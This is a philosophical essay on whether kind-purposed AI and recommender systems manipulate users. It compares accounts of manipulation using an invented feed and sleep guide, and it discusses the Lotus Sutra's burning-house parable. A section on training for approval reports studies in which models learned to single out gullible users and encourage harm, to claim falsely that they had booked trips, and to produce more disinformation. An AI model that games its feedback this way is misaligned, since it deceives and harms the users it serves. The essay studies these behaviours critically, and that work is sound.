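If the developer trains the feed to maximise her total viewing over many steps, *r*₂ counts towards the reward, so the feed has an incentive to change her state of mind, perhaps by leaving her restless. If only the minutes she spends on the current video counted, the feed would get no reward for any later viewing this change caused. Longer horizons therefore give a system more opportunities for manipulation, such as getting someone addicted, which no recommender can do with one video but might do with a thousand.

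The guide's diagram can look much the same. If the guide's reward is the number of nights on which she puts her phone away, a path runs from its message to that reward through her desire to stay up. So the guide has an incentive to change her too, and she signed up because she wanted it to. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe.

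A causal diagram can show the problem with training the guide on ratings. The guide's reply affects the user's mood, which affects her rating. Her sleep belongs in the diagram too, but no arrow leads from it to the reward unless tired users give worse ratings later and those ratings count. The engineers could include later ratings by extending the period over which ratings count, but this would also give the guide more time to make her dependent on it.

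An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee manipulative behaviour, because a system may have too little data or training to learn which behaviour is rewarded. Manipulative behaviour can also arise without such an incentive. A language model might write a line that makes people feel guilty because the novels and websites it was trained on are full of such lines. The guide could therefore send the message about her friends even if its reward were exactly what the founder would have wanted.

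Carroll and colleagues use the concept of intent to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. They define a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for making it safe.

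Researchers have proposed several ways to measure intent. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner say, roughly, that a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and could expect no better result from any alternative, given its own model of the world and its own objective. But it is hard to find out what model of the world a language model has. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggest instead asking whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If users became immune to guilt about their streaks, and the feed switched to flattery and kept them watching as long as before, that would suggest the feed had been planning for their attention all along.

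This wouldn't show that the feed had the kind of intention Noggle's 1996 account requires. The feed is like the designer who tried ten wordings and kept the most effective one, except that we can't ask the feed whether it ever considered if the guilt was deserved.

Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as a matter of degree and think it is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. The claim about coercion seems too broad, because the woman may notice what the feed is doing and resent it without being coerced.

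A kind aim seems most relevant to harm, since a developer who wants to help will try to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. By that definition, the guide's message might be harmless if it got her to bed. But if a plain reminder would have worked just as well, the message left her worse off than the reminder would have, because it made her feel guilty for a minute.

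Choosing a comparison is even harder for a recommender that someone has used for years. We could compare her with the person she was when she joined, but people change anyway, and many changes are good. Or we could ask how she would have changed without the recommender, but then we need to know what she would have had instead, which might be a chronological feed, a competitor's app, or no app. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users directly, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. This would give weight to the user's own aim, which may conflict directly with the company's.

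### A page that nobody chose

Companies often compare designs with an A/B test, which randomly shows each user one of two versions and measures which works better. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) discusses a point by Harry Brignull, author of a book about deceptive design, that software can run such tests automatically and put the winning version into use. A designer who wanted only a "good" page may then end up with one that exploits its visitors.

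Imagine that a designer at the guide's company sets up the page where users cancel. She loads a few dozen button labels and layouts from a library, tells the software to keep the versions that retain the most subscribers, and goes on holiday. The first test compares the labels "Cancel subscription" and "Give up on my sleep", showing each to a thousand people. 700 people cancel with the first label and 610 with the second, so the software keeps the second. In the next test, it keeps a layout that puts the button below a list of the user's friends. After six rounds, the page is hard to get through and makes people feel ashamed of leaving.

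Nobody chose this page, the designer never saw it, and the software has no concept of shame. Whoever wrote "Give up on my sleep" may have meant it to hurt, but the line could equally have been a joke or the output of a language model. As noted in the Cardiff post, many people would call the page manipulative, yet the process that produced it involved none of the bad intentions by which intention-based accounts identify manipulation.

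Carroll and colleagues warn that dropping the requirement of intent altogether could count too much as manipulation, because a system that tries things at random may do something covert, harmful and well rewarded just once, more or less by accident. The software was in roughly that position when it showed "Give up on my sleep" to the first thousand people, because it had no evidence yet about what the label would do. Everyone afterwards saw the label because it had worked on those first thousand. If the software has anything like an intention, it acquires it at that point. As long as the experiment continues, the software would also pass the test of changing its behaviour when the effects change, because it would drop the label if people began to cancel more often.

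Giving the software a benevolent target would not necessarily have made the page kinder. If the designer had told it to maximise the number of nights on which users put their phones away, it might still have selected "Don't let your friends down", if guilt gets people to bed. The designer would have chosen a benevolent goal but left the software to select whichever method worked best.

### Manipulation by something without intentions

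One response is that a machine can't manipulate anyone. Jongepier and Klenk describe a general intentionality requirement, that a manipulator must be an agent who can form intentions and act on them. If software can't do this, it can only be an instrument, like a demagogue's megaphone. They distinguish the general requirement from a specific one, that the manipulator's intention must also have a particular content, such as getting someone to hold a false belief.

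The designer who went on holiday satisfies the general requirement, because she is a person who meant to influence whether people cancelled. She fails Noggle's specific requirement, because she wasn't trying to make anybody feel undeserved shame. Someone who accepts both requirements must therefore say that the page manipulates nobody. A company could then avoid manipulating its customers by never looking at what its software selects. But we could still blame the company for negligence, just as we can blame a landlord when a tenant falls on a rotten staircase without claiming that he pushed the tenant.

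There may also be no single guilty person. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement is an emergent phenomenon, similar to collective action, that can't be traced to any individual's explicit or implicit intentions.

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson are more willing to say that machines manipulate. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, they develop a view on which an Instagram algorithm can manipulate users even though its engineer never intended it to. The view has trouble excluding influences that aren't manipulation. In one of their cases, somebody triggers a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship. This bypasses his reasoning, but the person hasn't manipulated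 him. Pepp and her co-authors are optimistic that they can revise the view to exclude Daniel's case and still include the algorithm.

One difference they could use is that the algorithm shows a post because similar posts have kept people scrolling, whereas the person who affected Daniel presumably wasn't there because of the effect on him. This is close to what Klenk means by saying an influence has a function. It also fits the cancellation page, where a label stays because of its effect on people.

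In their chapter for the collection, Pepp and her co-authors also consider talking as if machines could manipulate us, even if they literally can't, and asking what purpose we want the concept to serve. How we define manipulation has practical effects. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that checks a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of ordering a certain meal. Engineers who think manipulation must be hidden might add a note explaining how the assistant produced the message. If they think manipulation can be a form of pressure, they will have to address the shaming.

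Sven Nyholm, writing in the same collection, defends a position between these. He follows Baron in treating manipulativeness as a vice, and doubts that any current technology is the kind of moral agent that can have vices. But he thinks technologies can influence people in a "manipulation-like" way. A robot built to seem in love with its owner may deceive him and play on his loneliness, much as a human manipulator would. Nyholm also thinks that people and machines can manipulate someone together. The machine may do most of the influencing for a while without anyone steering it, but people designed it, monitor it, update it and decide whether to keep using it.

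The idea of teamwork fits the feed, because its software does what the company wants when it keeps people watching. It fits the guide less well if training on ratings has taught the guide to encourage late nights. The guide then works against its designers' goal, and if the team's goals are those of its human members, the team is failing rather than manipulating anyone. "Manipulation-like" may describe that case better, though the term doesn't identify who is responsible.

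We might criticize the designers for a lack of care. On Klenk's indifference account, it matters whether they chose their method out of concern for showing users good reasons, and leaving the choice to an automatic test is one way to lack that concern. The founder could be open to this criticism even if she wants everyone to sleep soundly. She has a better excuse if she didn't know what such tests tend to select than if she has spent six months reading letters from users who felt ashamed.

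### What training for approval produces

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on what happens when a model learns from its users' approval. The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. Over several rounds, training made replies like the approved ones more likely. The conversations started from 128,000 different prompts and covered therapy, booking travel, politics, and advice about risky choices.

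In the therapy conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and some of them rewarded the model for encouraging them. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from what it knew of their characters, and it encouraged them while giving everybody else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no worse than before training.

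The researchers trained the model to get higher ratings. They didn't tell it to exploit gullible users, but doing so raised its ratings. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat such users differently even when there are only a few of them. Because the users were simulated, we can't infer how common such people are or how far a real one would go along with the model.

Williams and colleagues examined the written reasoning of a version of the model trained with users, 10% of whom were exploitable. The model almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often proposed deceiving users for their own good. If the stated goal were the one that counted, this would be paternalistic manipulation. But the model gave kind reasons for whatever training had rewarded, even when it had to misread the user's situation to do so. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*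 (2025) likewise found that models increasingly rationalised what training had rewarded when their instructions told them to do the opposite. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

Williams and colleagues also tried to correct the model. Mixing in safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. But in the travel conversations, where the booking tool was broken, the original training had taught the model to falsely claim it had booked the trip. When trained with the filter, it stopped lying and learned to talk customers out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

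In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. They told the models to stay truthful. After one form of training, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's in about 57.5% of comparisons, but the share containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%.

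The same training made Llama's posts slightly more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so training for approval doesn't always make a model less honest. In the other tasks, though, both models became somewhat more misleading or inflammatory. Qwen's results show that a developer can ask for truthfulness, and presumably want it, while rewarding something else.

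Outsiders usually can't see what a company rewards. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to infer this from chatbots' behaviour, using about 47,000 turns of conversation between people and GPT-4.1, Character.AI or Replika. They sorted users' messages by the kind of vulnerability they revealed and the chatbots' replies by type, then estimated the "effective reward" that would best explain each system's pattern of replies. When users were distressed, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika asked questions and offered warmth. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions.

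Chu and colleagues say that this method can't recover the objective a company actually used in training. For example, Replika's questions about how people's day was and what was worrying them could come from either a chatbot that had learned to help lonely people or one that had learned to keep them talking.

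## One technique used by two systems: the tests compared

We can't tell from Replika's questions what its makers rewarded. Suppose instead that we know what two companies want, but their products, the feed and the guide, both send a user the message "People who stop now usually regret it." The feed sends this when she is about to close the app, so "stop" means stop watching. The guide sends it when she is about to quit its six-week programme for cutting down on late-night videos, so "stop" means quit the programme.

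Both messages reach her late in the evening, when she is low after a bad day at work. At each company, software tested dozens of lines at different times of day and kept this combination because it lost the fewest users. Nobody at either company has asked whether the line is true, and neither message mentions the testing or the timing.

### What the message does to her estimate

The figures in this example are invented. Before seeing either message, the user thinks there is a 30% chance that she will regret stopping. After seeing either one, she puts the chance at 70%. Whether her new estimate is more or less accurate depends on the true chance, which we can take to be the share of people in her position who stop and later regret it.

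In both cases, the message raises her estimate from 30% to 70%. If only 10% of people regret closing the feed, her estimate goes from 20 percentage points too high to 60 points too high. If 70% of people regret leaving the guide's programme, her estimate was 40 points too low and the message corrects it exactly. But if the true figure for the guide is 40%, her estimate goes from 10 points too low to 30 points too high.

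The table gives the verdict of each of the four tests, where "yes" means that the message is manipulation.

| | Feed, true chance 10% | Guide, true chance 70% | Guide, true chance 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her error before the message | 20 points | 40 points | 10 points |
| Her error after the message | 60 points | 0 points | 30 points |
| Intention-based account | No | No | No |
| Indifference account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
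| Process-based account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect-based account | Yes | No | Yes |

The intention-based verdicts are all "no" because nobody was trying to give her a belief they thought was false. The indifference verdicts are all "yes" because nobody chose the line for what it would show her, even where it is true. The process-based row uses the version that tests for hidden influence on a weakness. She can read the line, but she can't see that the software picked an hour when she is easier to sway. The effect-based row uses the version that tests for a mistake. If it tested for a loss instead, the verdict on the guide might be "no" in the last column too, provided she stays in the programme and sleeps better.

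None of these verdicts depends on the guide's kind purpose. Only the effect-based account gives different verdicts in different cases, and its verdicts depend on the true figures. If 70% of users did regret closing the feed, perhaps because most of them were lonely and the videos cheered them up, this account would clear the feed as well. When the true figure for the guide is 40%, its message gets the same four verdicts as the feed's.

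A message that moves someone's estimate from one figure to another makes it more accurate only if the truth is closer to the second figure. For a move from 30% to 70%, the true chance has to be above 50%, which is roughly what "usually" means, but only by coincidence. Suppose another user of the guide starts at 60%, the line moves her to 90%, and the truth is 55%. The line is still true, but her error has grown from 5 points to 35. A company that wants to leave its users better informed therefore has to find out what they believe after reading a line, as well as whether the line is true.

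### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the designers at both companies learn the true figures, 10% for the feed and 40% for the guide, and keep the line because it works. The intention-based verdict changes to "yes" for both. The guide's designers want the user to sleep, but they are trying to keep her in the programme by making her believe something they know is false. The other three verdicts stay the same.

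The designers might reply that nobody takes the word "usually" seriously, and that the line works only because any message makes people pause. In that case they would not be using a false belief to keep her. They could test this by sending "Are you sure?" instead, which makes no claim about regret. If far fewer people stayed after seeing that question, it would be hard to maintain that the false belief was a side effect.

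Suppose the company in the original case checks the guide's claim. It asks people a month after they leave the programme whether they regret leaving, and it deletes the line unless more than half say yes. If the true figure is 70%, the line stays. The indifference verdict may then change to "no", because the company would have deleted the line if it had been false, even though it worked.

The verdict on Klenk's test may change, but not certainly, because the company has checked only the wording, not the timing. The software still sends the line at whatever hour keeps the most people. To pass the test completely, the guide would need to choose the hour because the information is useful to her then, for instance because she is making up her mind. The process-based verdict is still "yes" for a similar reason, since a true statistic can take advantage of someone's tiredness.

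If the true figure is 40%, a good survey would lead the company to drop the line, leaving no message to judge. But suppose only 50 of 200 leavers reply, and 35 of them have regrets, because people who are glad they left often don't answer. The company then honestly believes that the figure is 70%. Its care may change the indifference verdict to "no", but the user's error still grows from 10 points to 30, so the effect-based verdict is still "yes".

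Next, suppose the guide doesn't check anything but does disclose its method. Under the line it adds, "We're showing you this now because people are most likely to stay when they see it late at night." The influence is no longer hidden, so the process-based verdict in the table changes to "no". If the process-based test is instead whether the influence uses pressure or a weakness the person can't easily resist, the verdict can stay the same, because she is just as tired after learning that the guide is taking advantage of her tiredness.

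Disclosure could also lead her to discount the line's claim, whether it is true or false. Suppose she goes up only to 45% after reading the note. If the truth is 40%, her error falls from 10 points to 5 instead of growing to 30, and the effect-based verdict also changes to "no". But if the truth is 70%, her error falls only to 25 points, whereas the line on its own would have removed it.

Where the company puts the note matters. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* uses a transparency criterion from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudging, to argue that nudges are not necessarily manipulation. It also argues that a nudge may be unacceptable even if it satisfies John Rawls's publicity principle, which roughly requires officials to be able to defend a policy in public. The guide's company might satisfy that principle with a paragraph on its website about message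 testing, and might willingly defend the practice to a journalist, but the user would still not know at 11:40 p.m. why she was seeing the line.

Finally, suppose that when she joined the programme, she ticked a box that read, "If I try to quit, talk me out of it." Goodin's test depends on whether a deception goes against what the person wants, so by that test the message may no longer be manipulation. The hidden-influence verdict becomes uncertain, because she knows to expect such a message but not that the guide will wait until she is tired. The indifference verdict doesn't change, because her request doesn't give anyone a reason to choose the line for what it shows her. The effect-based verdict doesn't change either, because if the truth is 40%, her belief still ends up further from it.

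Her request also leaves doubt about what she wants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people often plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then choose the immediate one as the rewards get closer. States such as hunger also change what people want. So on Thursday night she may sincerely want to leave a programme that on Sunday morning she sincerely wanted to finish. Neither wish is clearly the real one. She was rested on Sunday, but by Thursday she has tried the programme for four days and may have found that it doesn't suit her.

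Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to influence people's values in ways that are, among other things, "reflectively endorsed" and "epistemically grounded". Her request partly meets the first requirement but doesn't help meet the second, because asking someone to persuade her doesn't make a false statistic a better reason to stay.

People sometimes want false information for their own good, though. Cohen describes someone who sets an alarm clock ten minutes fast to create a false sense of urgency, and he counts this as the first manipulation of the day. If people can manipulate themselves on purpose, the guide can presumably manipulate a user who has asked it to. But the clock's owner knows that it is wrong, whereas the user may have assumed that the guide would talk her out of quitting by telling her the truth. A box that read "Tell me whatever works" would make her case more like the clock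 owner's.

### What makes two techniques the same

People often argue about well-meant influence by appealing to consistency. Wilkinson opens a discussion of nudging with the complaint that we don't like manipulation when companies use it to sell us things, so we shouldn't like it when governments use it on us. One could similarly argue that the guide's message is manipulation because the feed's message is manipulation and the guide uses the same technique. That argument works only if the two techniques are the same in the way that matters.

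The two systems use identical wording, but the claim differs because "stop" refers to something different in each case. Suppose a man shouts "The bridge is out!" at a passing driver. If the bridge has collapsed, he may save her life. If it hasn't, he sends her on a pointless forty-mile detour. Using the same four words doesn't mean he treated her the same way in both cases.

The timing is also less similar than it looks. When she is tired and miserable, her immediate desire is to watch another episode. The feed tells her that she will regret *not* watching, which gives her an excuse to do what already tempts her. The guide's message works against the temptation, because leaving the programme would free her to watch. Both systems exploit how easily she is swayed at that hour, but only the feed's message also appeals to her craving. Someone who objects to exploiting weaknesses can therefore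 object to both messages, but more strongly to the feed's.

We could also compare the messages by whether they give her a real reason. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy rejects the assumption that nudges bypass reasoning, arguing that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms designed to respond to reasons of that kind. If most people in her position regret leaving the programme, that is a reason to think twice, and even a tired person can take it in at a glance. So when the true figure is 70%, the guide gives her a good reason in a form she can use. The feed offers her a reason that doesn't exist, because its true figure is 10%.

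On this comparison, the guide's technique differs from the feed's when the figure is 70%, but is much closer to it when the figure is 40%. The guide's developer has an equally kind purpose in both cases, so saying that the guide is for the user's own good does not yet show that the techniques differ. A defender of the guide has to show that the line is true, or at least that it leaves users with a more accurate estimate.

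On an indifference account, the relevant comparison is how the companies chose the line. Both let software keep whatever worked, so by this standard the techniques are the same, regardless of the figures.

The argument from consistency therefore can't settle which test is right, because we need something like a test to decide which similarities count. Someone who says the techniques are the same because the words and the hour match is already judging influence by how it works, while someone who replies that one line is true and the other false is already judging it by its relation to the user's reasons. If the user found out everything, she could complain to the feed's company, "You told me something false to keep me watching." If the guide's figure is 70%, her only complaint to its company could be, "You waited until I was tired to tell me."

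### Choosing a definition for a purpose

A judge who has to decide about the guide can't wait for philosophers to agree on one test. Justin D'Ambrosio, a philosopher of language, thinks there may be no single correct definition for them to find. He had defined manipulation as intentional, covertly non-cooperative influence, and he describes manipulators as false friends. When he presented this definition, audience members told him that a different one was obviously right, but they disagreed about which. This led him to conclude, in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, that the word covers a "cloud" of closely related concepts. These concepts cover mostly the same ordinary cases but differ on unusual ones, such as manipulation that nobody intended. In an unusual case, we have to choose a definition, and we should choose one that suits our purpose.

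On this view, the "yes" and "no" verdicts in the table needn't contradict each other. A company deciding whether to dismiss a designer for dishonesty would want a definition that requires an intention to mislead. A team deciding which messages to remove from an app would probably prefer one based on the effect on users, because a mistaken belief can do the same damage whether or not anyone intended it.

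People may choose a definition that suits them. D'Ambrosio quotes George Orwell's remark that the defenders of every kind of regime claim that it is a democracy. The guide's company would have a similar motive to adopt a definition under which its message is not manipulation. A judge can guard against this by settling the purpose of the decision, and therefore the definition, before looking at who sent the message.

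### Treating manipulation as a matter of degree

A judge could ask how manipulative each message is instead of choosing one definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" has what she calls combinatorial vagueness. The word is connected with several features, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses, inhibiting rational deliberation and being unethical, but no single feature is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative.

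Ackerman's list fits how people ordinarily use the word "manipulation", but a judge should be careful with the last feature. It means a kind aim could make the guide's message less manipulative just by making it less wrong. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence has the same effect.

*Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen 2025) develops a fuller version of this approach. Cohen points out that argument and other kinds of influence are usually mixed together, often inseparably, and that nobody remarks on most such mixtures. But if certain features of an influence gradually change, at some point we start to see it as manipulation, which he thinks means seeing one person as operating another like a machine.

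In *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, the next chapter of the same book, Cohen lists ten features that can contribute to this impression:

- what kind of intention lies behind the influence
- how intense the intention is
- whether the influencer gets into the person's head
- whether the influencer exploits a psychological vulnerability
- whether the influence bypasses or subverts rational control
- how far it lacks transparency
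- what effect it has on the person
- whether the influencer acts for the influencer's own sake
- whether the person becomes a pawn in the influencer's grand plan
- how little we would normally expect such influence

The more of these features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

Here a benevolent aim helps determine whether an influence is manipulation at all, because one of the ten features is whether the influencer acts in its own interest. In the table, by contrast, the guide's purpose made no difference to any verdict. But both messages exploit a vulnerable moment, and neither is open about it. The guide's purpose therefore makes its message less typical of manipulation than the feed's, but doesn't necessarily take it out of the category. The two systems also differ only partly in whose interest they serve, because the guide's company too earns money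 when the user stays, through a monthly subscription fee.

One of the other features, what people expect of each system, may count against the guide. Most people expect a video app to try to keep them watching, but they expect an adviser to be honest with them, so the same line could seem more manipulative coming from the guide.

The feed's message adds 40 points to the user's error, and the guide's adds 20 when the true figure is 40%. Those points measure only one effect on the user. They don't reflect the timing, the secrecy or whose interests the message served, so the figures in the table can't serve as scores for manipulation, and the larger figure doesn't make the feed's message twice as manipulative.

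Cohen also relies on perception to decide which combinations of features amount to manipulation, and people may perceive the same message differently. A grateful user might see the guide as a friend who persuaded her. Her brother, who knows that software tried dozens of lines on people until it found one that kept them from leaving, might say it manipulated her. Since Cohen finds no sharp line between manipulation and other influence, a judge who must allow or forbid the message needs another basis for a cut-off, such as how much harm a false estimate could do.

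### Naming the fault and dropping the label

Anne Barnhill suggests that we often don't need to decide whether an influence is manipulation. She reaches this view by applying several philosophical accounts to political messages, including a 2018 advertisement from Donald Trump's team that showed a caravan of Central American migrants alongside a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. On Noggle's 1996 account, the advertisement wasn't manipulative if its makers thought viewers ought to be as afraid as it was meant to make them, though others may see it as a paradigm of manipulation.

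Another example is Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which told undecided voters about his positions on the issues they cared about most. Barnhill supposes that everything the campaign told them was true. The campaign may have improved their thinking by using their limited attention well, or distorted it by leaving out positions they might have disliked. Even people who accept the same account of manipulation could disagree about which it did.

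In *How philosophy might contribute*, Barnhill (2022) gives three reasons for not concentrating on the label "manipulation". First, philosophers are unlikely to agree on a definition. Second, the questions that matter in practice are whether an influence is a problem, why, and who should do something about it. Third, if we start by sorting influences into manipulation and everything else, we may overlook bad ones that don't meet our definition, or treat them as less serious. She would rather treat a charge of manipulation as a sign that something may be wrong, and then ask whether the influence is covert, whether it is false or true but misleading, whether it plays on a weakness, and whether it fails to make people reflect when the situation calls for reflection.

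These questions about the guide are easier to answer than whether it manipulates anyone. If the true figure is 40%, "usually" is false, the timing exploits her tiredness, and she doesn't know why she is seeing the line. The company could fix these faults by writing "four in ten people who leave regret it", saving the message for the next morning, and explaining how it chose the wording. If the true figure is 70%, only the first fault disappears. A judge could require all three changes without calling the message manipulation.

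Barnhill also asks what an influence does when many people use it. One false line in one app may do little harm. But if every sleep, diet and language app tells its users that people who quit usually regret it, users may learn to ignore such statements, including the true ones. Looking at one user's estimate wouldn't reveal this harm, and companies with kind aims could cause it as easily as other companies.

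Her approach has limits. A judge applying a rule that contains the word "manipulation" can't drop the word. And after naming a fault, we still have to decide how bad it is, which Barnhill says depends partly on the relationship between the influencer and the person. The user went to the guide for help and has reason to trust it, but she may never have had reason to trust the feed. That could make the guide's attempt to keep her in the programme more welcome, but it could also make a false statistic a worse betrayal.

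## Whether a kind aim removes the manipulation or only excuses it

The company behind the guide could defend its message by saying that helping a user isn't manipulating her, or by admitting that it manipulated her and saying that her sleep was worth it. The same choice comes up about lying in a story from the Lotus Sutra, a Buddhist scripture that Herman (1997), in *The way of the lotus*, dates to about the first or second century CE.

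*The Parable of the Vehicles* (Reeves, 2026) recounts a story the Buddha tells his disciple Śāriputra. A rich man's house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He shouts at them to come out, but they are too absorbed in their games to listen. He considers carrying them out by force and realises that this won't work either. So he tells them that outside the gate they will find carts drawn by goats, deer and oxen, the toys they have always wanted. They rush out and ask for the carts, and he gives each of them something better, a large carriage drawn by a white ox. The Buddha then asks Śāriputra whether the father was guilty of falsehood. Śāriputra says no, and the Buddha agrees.

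### Why Śāriputra says the father told no lie

Śāriputra's first reason is that the children survived, so they "should be considered to have already been given the toys" (as translated in 500 Yojanas' *Day 6*). This reason concerns the result, so it would also clear a thief who hadn't noticed the fire and shouted to the children about nonexistent carts to get them out of the house. They would survive because of him, but he would still have lied. A good result may be a reason to forgive a false statement, but it doesn't show that the speaker was honest.

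Śāriputra also says that the father would have been innocent even if he had given the children nothing, because he meant from the start to get them out by some device. This defence rests on his intention, so it would still apply if they had ignored him and stayed in the fire. But it is a strange defence. A man who promises his son a cart and then loses his money breaks his word without having lied, but if he planned all along to say whatever would work, he looks more like a liar.

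Śāriputra presumably has in mind the father's benevolent aim of saving the children. To achieve it, the father wanted them to believe in the carts. In Burton Watson's translation of *The Lotus Sutra*, he tells them that the carts "are outside the gate right now". If no carts were there, that was false, however generous he was afterwards.

Finally, Śāriputra points out that the father gave the children larger carts than he had promised, in order to benefit them. In The Zen Gateway's *The Illuminated Lotus Sutra Chapter 3 Extract 5* (2021), which follows J. H. C. Kern's translation, he adds that the father had no motive except love. This reason combines a result with an intention. It is a good answer to the complaint that the father broke a promise, since a child who expected a goat-cart got a splendid carriage instead.

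In *Ethical Implications of Upāya-Kauśalya*, Cheung (2015) thinks the gift gives this father a stronger defence than a physician has in a later chapter of the sutra. The physician's children have taken poison, and some of them are too confused to swallow the antidote. He leaves home and sends a messenger to tell them he has died. Grief brings them to their senses, they take the medicine, and he comes back. The sutra clears him of falsehood too, but Cheung observes that he plainly told someone to lie and that nothing he did afterwards made the message true.

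The Chinese monk Tao-sheng wrote an early commentary on the burning house, and 500 Yojanas' *Tao-sheng* includes his explanation of Śāriputra's answer. He says that preserving life is a benefit great enough to "make up for and neutralize what would otherwise be false". If the benefit makes up for a falsehood, the father still told one, whereas if it neutralises the falsehood, none is left. Tao-sheng concludes that the father told no falsehood, but making up for one would support only the weaker conclusion that he was right to say what he did.

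Those who composed the sutra had a reason to prefer the stronger conclusion. Nance's *Tall tales, tathāgatas, and truth* describes a standard Buddhist view that lying is harmful, that buddhas never lie, and that people who do risk consequences such as being born without a tongue. The father in the story stands for the Buddha, so if the father had lied, even justifiably, the Buddha would be a liar too.

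### Skillful means

Buddhists call the father's device an example of skillful means (*upāya-kauśalya* in Sanskrit), the practice of fitting what one says or does to a particular audience so that it helps them. The Buddha explains that he has done this himself by teaching several paths to people who weren't ready to hear that all the paths lead to the same goal.

Reeves (1998), in *Appropriate Means as an Ethical Doctrine in the Lotus Sūtra*, holds that skillful means in the sutra are always for someone else's sake, suited to that person, and effective. He therefore objects to the common translation "expedient", which suggests doing what is advantageous instead of what is right. On his reading, Śāriputra clears the father simply because the device succeeded in saving lives. This fits what Śāriputra says about the children's survival, but not his claim that the father's intention was enough.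 It also means that nobody can be sure of using skillful means until afterwards, since the same words from the same loving father would not have counted as skillful means if the children had stayed inside.

But Reeves doesn't think a good result makes the motive good. In the sutra, the Buddha thanks his enemy Devadatta, because dealing with him helped the Buddha develop virtues such as compassion. Reeves says this doesn't turn Devadatta's evil motives into good ones. Similarly, the cousin's lie about cancer was still malicious, even though it led doctors to a tumour.

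Keown (1998), in *Paternalism in the Lotus Sūtra*, is more critical. He compares the sutra's image of the Buddha as a wise father or physician with modern medical ethics, and suggests that writings that turn skillful means into an ethical rule give too much weight to doing people good and too little to respecting their autonomy. This objection would apply even if the father had not lied, because a doctor can override a patient's wishes while telling him only the truth.

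Goodman (2011), in *Paternalist Deception in the Lotus Sūtra*, takes the sutra to permit deceiving people for their own benefit in certain circumstances. On this reading, the father deceives his children and is right to do so. Goodman distinguishes weak paternalism, which uses deception or coercion on people who are not fully rational, from strong paternalism, which uses them on ordinary adults. Tricking the children in the fire is weak paternalism, and few people would object to it. But the sutra applies the lesson to adults, which most people today would call strong paternalism. Goodman explains this by the view, held in the sutra's Mahāyāna Buddhist tradition, that ordinary people are so irrational that they are relevantly like the insane.

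Goodman thinks recent psychology gives this view some support, but he doesn't conclude that governments may deceive their citizens, because politicians aren't qualified to use such power, though some spiritual teachers may be. So for him, a kind aim isn't enough even to justify a deception, since many kind people don't know better than the person deceived, and the deceiver has to.

Herman discusses another of the sutra's devices, though not the burning house. A guide is leading travellers along a terrible road towards a treasure. When they want to turn back, he conjures up a city where they can rest, and once they have recovered, he makes it vanish and tells them it was a phantom. Herman calls such methods "divine cunning", and he worries about their effect on the Buddha's message rather than about lying. If the message depends on what each listener can take in, there may be no single message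 left to believe. Nor could anyone fit one sermon to the abilities of everyone in a huge crowd, so a kind deceiver with many listeners is bound to misjudge some of them.

*Of noble lies and skill in means* (2009), a post on the blog Love of All Wisdom, argues that Plato's phrase "noble lie" is clearer than "skillful means" about what is going on, because it conveys both the kindness and the lie. Śāriputra, by contrast, uses the kindness to argue that there was no lie.

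Even if Śāriputra is right, the father may still have manipulated his children. In *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, Stokke distinguishes deception from manipulation. A doctor who lies to a patient about her illness to keep her from becoming depressed deceives her, but it isn't clear that the doctor manipulates her. A doctor who tells a patient that she will almost certainly go blind unless she exercises, knowing that the risk is tiny, does seem to manipulate her, because the lie is meant to get her to do something. The father was also trying to get his children to do something. Even if the carts had been at the gate and he had told the truth, he would have mentioned them only because they would get the children moving, and the children would have run out thinking about toys when they should have been thinking about the fire. On Klenk's indifference account, that is enough for manipulation.

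### Building the wrong into the word

One could try to extend Śāriputra's answer to manipulation by defining manipulation as wrongful influence. On that definition, the father manipulated nobody, because he did the right thing.

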